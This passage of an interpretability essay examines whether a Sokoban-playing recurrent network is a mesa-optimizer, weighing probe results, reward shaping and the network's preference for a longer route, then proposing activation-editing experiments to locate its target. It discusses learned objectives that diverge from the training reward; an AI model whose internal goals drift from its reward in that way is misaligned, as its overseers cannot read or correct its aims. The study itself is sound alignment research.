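The group suspects that the whole-board probes count the squares on the agent's path. If so, they can estimate the value accurately without comparing any plans, because the agent can expect more points when it has fewer steps left. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount of 0.97, and leaving aside the rewards for individual boxes, an agent that will finish the level in 30 steps can expect about 2.1 points, while one that will finish in ten can expect about 6.5.

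The probes did not find a separate value for each plan, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Every square on a board had the same training label, the network's value estimate for the whole position, so the one-square probes' training data had no examples of one route being worth more than another. The value estimate also does not choose moves. It is used to train the policy, which alone determines what the agent does. Whatever makes the network prefer one route to another must act earlier, when the network forms the arrows.

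### The mesa-optimizer claim

In the path-channel paper, Taufeeque and colleagues look for this preference in the arrows. They compare a path channel to a Q function, which scores each action in a given state. A strong "right" arrow on a square would then mean that pushing a box right from there is good. On this reading, the extension kernels pass scores along a path, and the competition between arrows picks the highest. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They add that its learned value function ignores path length, which is a harmless difference from the training reward.

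The evidence that the network runs a search algorithm is stronger than the 2024 results suggested. The paper's appendix lists four components of such an algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing what to explore, and a value function for selecting a plan. The network has at least a partial candidate for each. It keeps one of two routes for the same box, the values at walls influence which route it adopts, and the process also works on boards much larger than the training levels, which memorized responses would be unlikely to produce.

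The experiment with two half-built routes also shows that the network's selection doesn't follow the reward. If the box were the last one to place, a route of 7 pushes would be worth about 8.3 points and one of 13 pushes about 6.3, ignoring the steps the agent takes to walk around the box. A correct Q function would always give the shorter route a higher value, but the network chose the longer one when that route's arrows arrived with higher activation.

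But the same experiment makes it doubtful that the network has a value function at all. In MuZero, one can change the predicted value of an imagined line without changing its moves. In the DRC, the same activation both represents a route and ranks it, so weakening the activation erases the plan instead of lowering its score. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the DRC has no score separate from the route. The activation also measures how well a path connects, not what happens if the agent follows it, so it doesn't explain why the network in Bush and colleagues' study gave up a short, unblocked route that would have cut the agent off from another box.

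Abel and Ho offer a way to sort out part of this disagreement. They distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. Rewards and values are form, and what they mean is a preference for some ways of behaving over others. Two utility functions can assign different numbers to everything and still express the same preferences. A standard example is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning. If $\Phi(s)$ is any score for states, adding

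$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for a move from state $s$ to $s'$, with discount $\gamma$, leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

Sokoban's reward for individual boxes comes close to this. Let $\Phi$ be the number of boxes on targets. Without discounting, the formula gives 1 for placing a box and −1 for removing one, which are the actual rewards. With a discount of 0.97, it would also subtract 0.03 per step for every box on a target. The actual reward does not include this penalty, so it slightly favours placing boxes early.

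Under this distinction, a value function that ignores path length is mainly a difference in form. The network prefers short routes because they usually connect sooner, so its preferences mostly agree with the reward even though it computes no value that falls as the route gets longer. Its bias towards straight paths also fits the reward, because the agent needs at least two extra steps at each turn to get behind the box from the new side. The network favoured the longer route only after the researchers had written both routes into its memory, a state it would be unlikely to reach on its own.

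The network can be described as preferring to get boxes onto targets quickly, and if that is enough, the mesa-optimizer claim is reasonable. But this is a low bar, since one can ascribe preferences to almost anything that behaves consistently, including a habit. The claim is stronger if the preferences also combine with new information, and the evidence that they do is fairly good for walls, extra boxes and larger boards. The claim is weakest if it requires an explicitly represented objective, because no experiment has found one in this network that researchers could read or change without reading or changing a route. Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as a starting point for research on identifying a model's goal.

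### A test of which target a box is for

In the papers discussed here, neither Sokoban group reports a test that changes a box's target and leaves its route alone. Such a test would be feasible with the existing networks and tools.

The levels would need two boxes, X and Y, that have to leave through the same corridor into a room with one target on the left and one on the right. The other two boxes could stand next to their own targets. Either pairing of X and Y with the two targets solves the level, and by symmetry both take about the same number of steps. Inside the corridor, X's arrows are the same for either target, so the arrows on those squares can't be the source of any information there about X's target.

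1. **Find levels where the choice varies.** As with tied routes, the test works only if the agent doesn't always make the same choice. Moving the agent by one square, which sometimes changes the network's plan, could provide pairs of almost identical levels with different outcomes.

2. **Look for the target before the fork.** After a few thinking steps, train a probe on the activations at X's square to predict which target X will reach, and compare it with a probe on the raw board and with one that sees only the path channels. If nothing at X's square predicts the target, the pairing probably exists only as arrows beyond the fork.

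3. **Erase the route.** Use arrow edits to send X's route to the target that the network would not have chosen. Then stop editing, clear the path channels on the whole board and leave the other channels alone. If the network redraws the route to the edited target, something outside the arrows has stored it. If it returns to its usual choice, the target was only the end of the route.

4. **Swap the target.** Copy the activations at X's square from a run in which X went right into a run in which it is about to go left. Leave the arrows beyond the fork unchanged. A represented target should make the network redraw those arrows within a few ticks, and X should end up on the right. Random vectors of the same size, and activations from a different run in which X also went left, would show how much of the effect is just disturbance.

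5. **Block the way.** In the swapped runs, add a wall so that the right target takes a few more steps to reach than the left one, and add the same wall in runs without the swap. A sensible player might switch to the left target to save steps, but the cost of switching is the same in both sets of runs. If X goes right more often after the swap, the network is keeping to a target when the route to it changes.

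The third step needs no new probe and would be the easiest place to start. Its main risk is that clearing 59 channels may disturb the network too much for it to produce any sensible route. The researchers would first have to check that the network still solves these levels when the channels are cleared but no arrows are edited.
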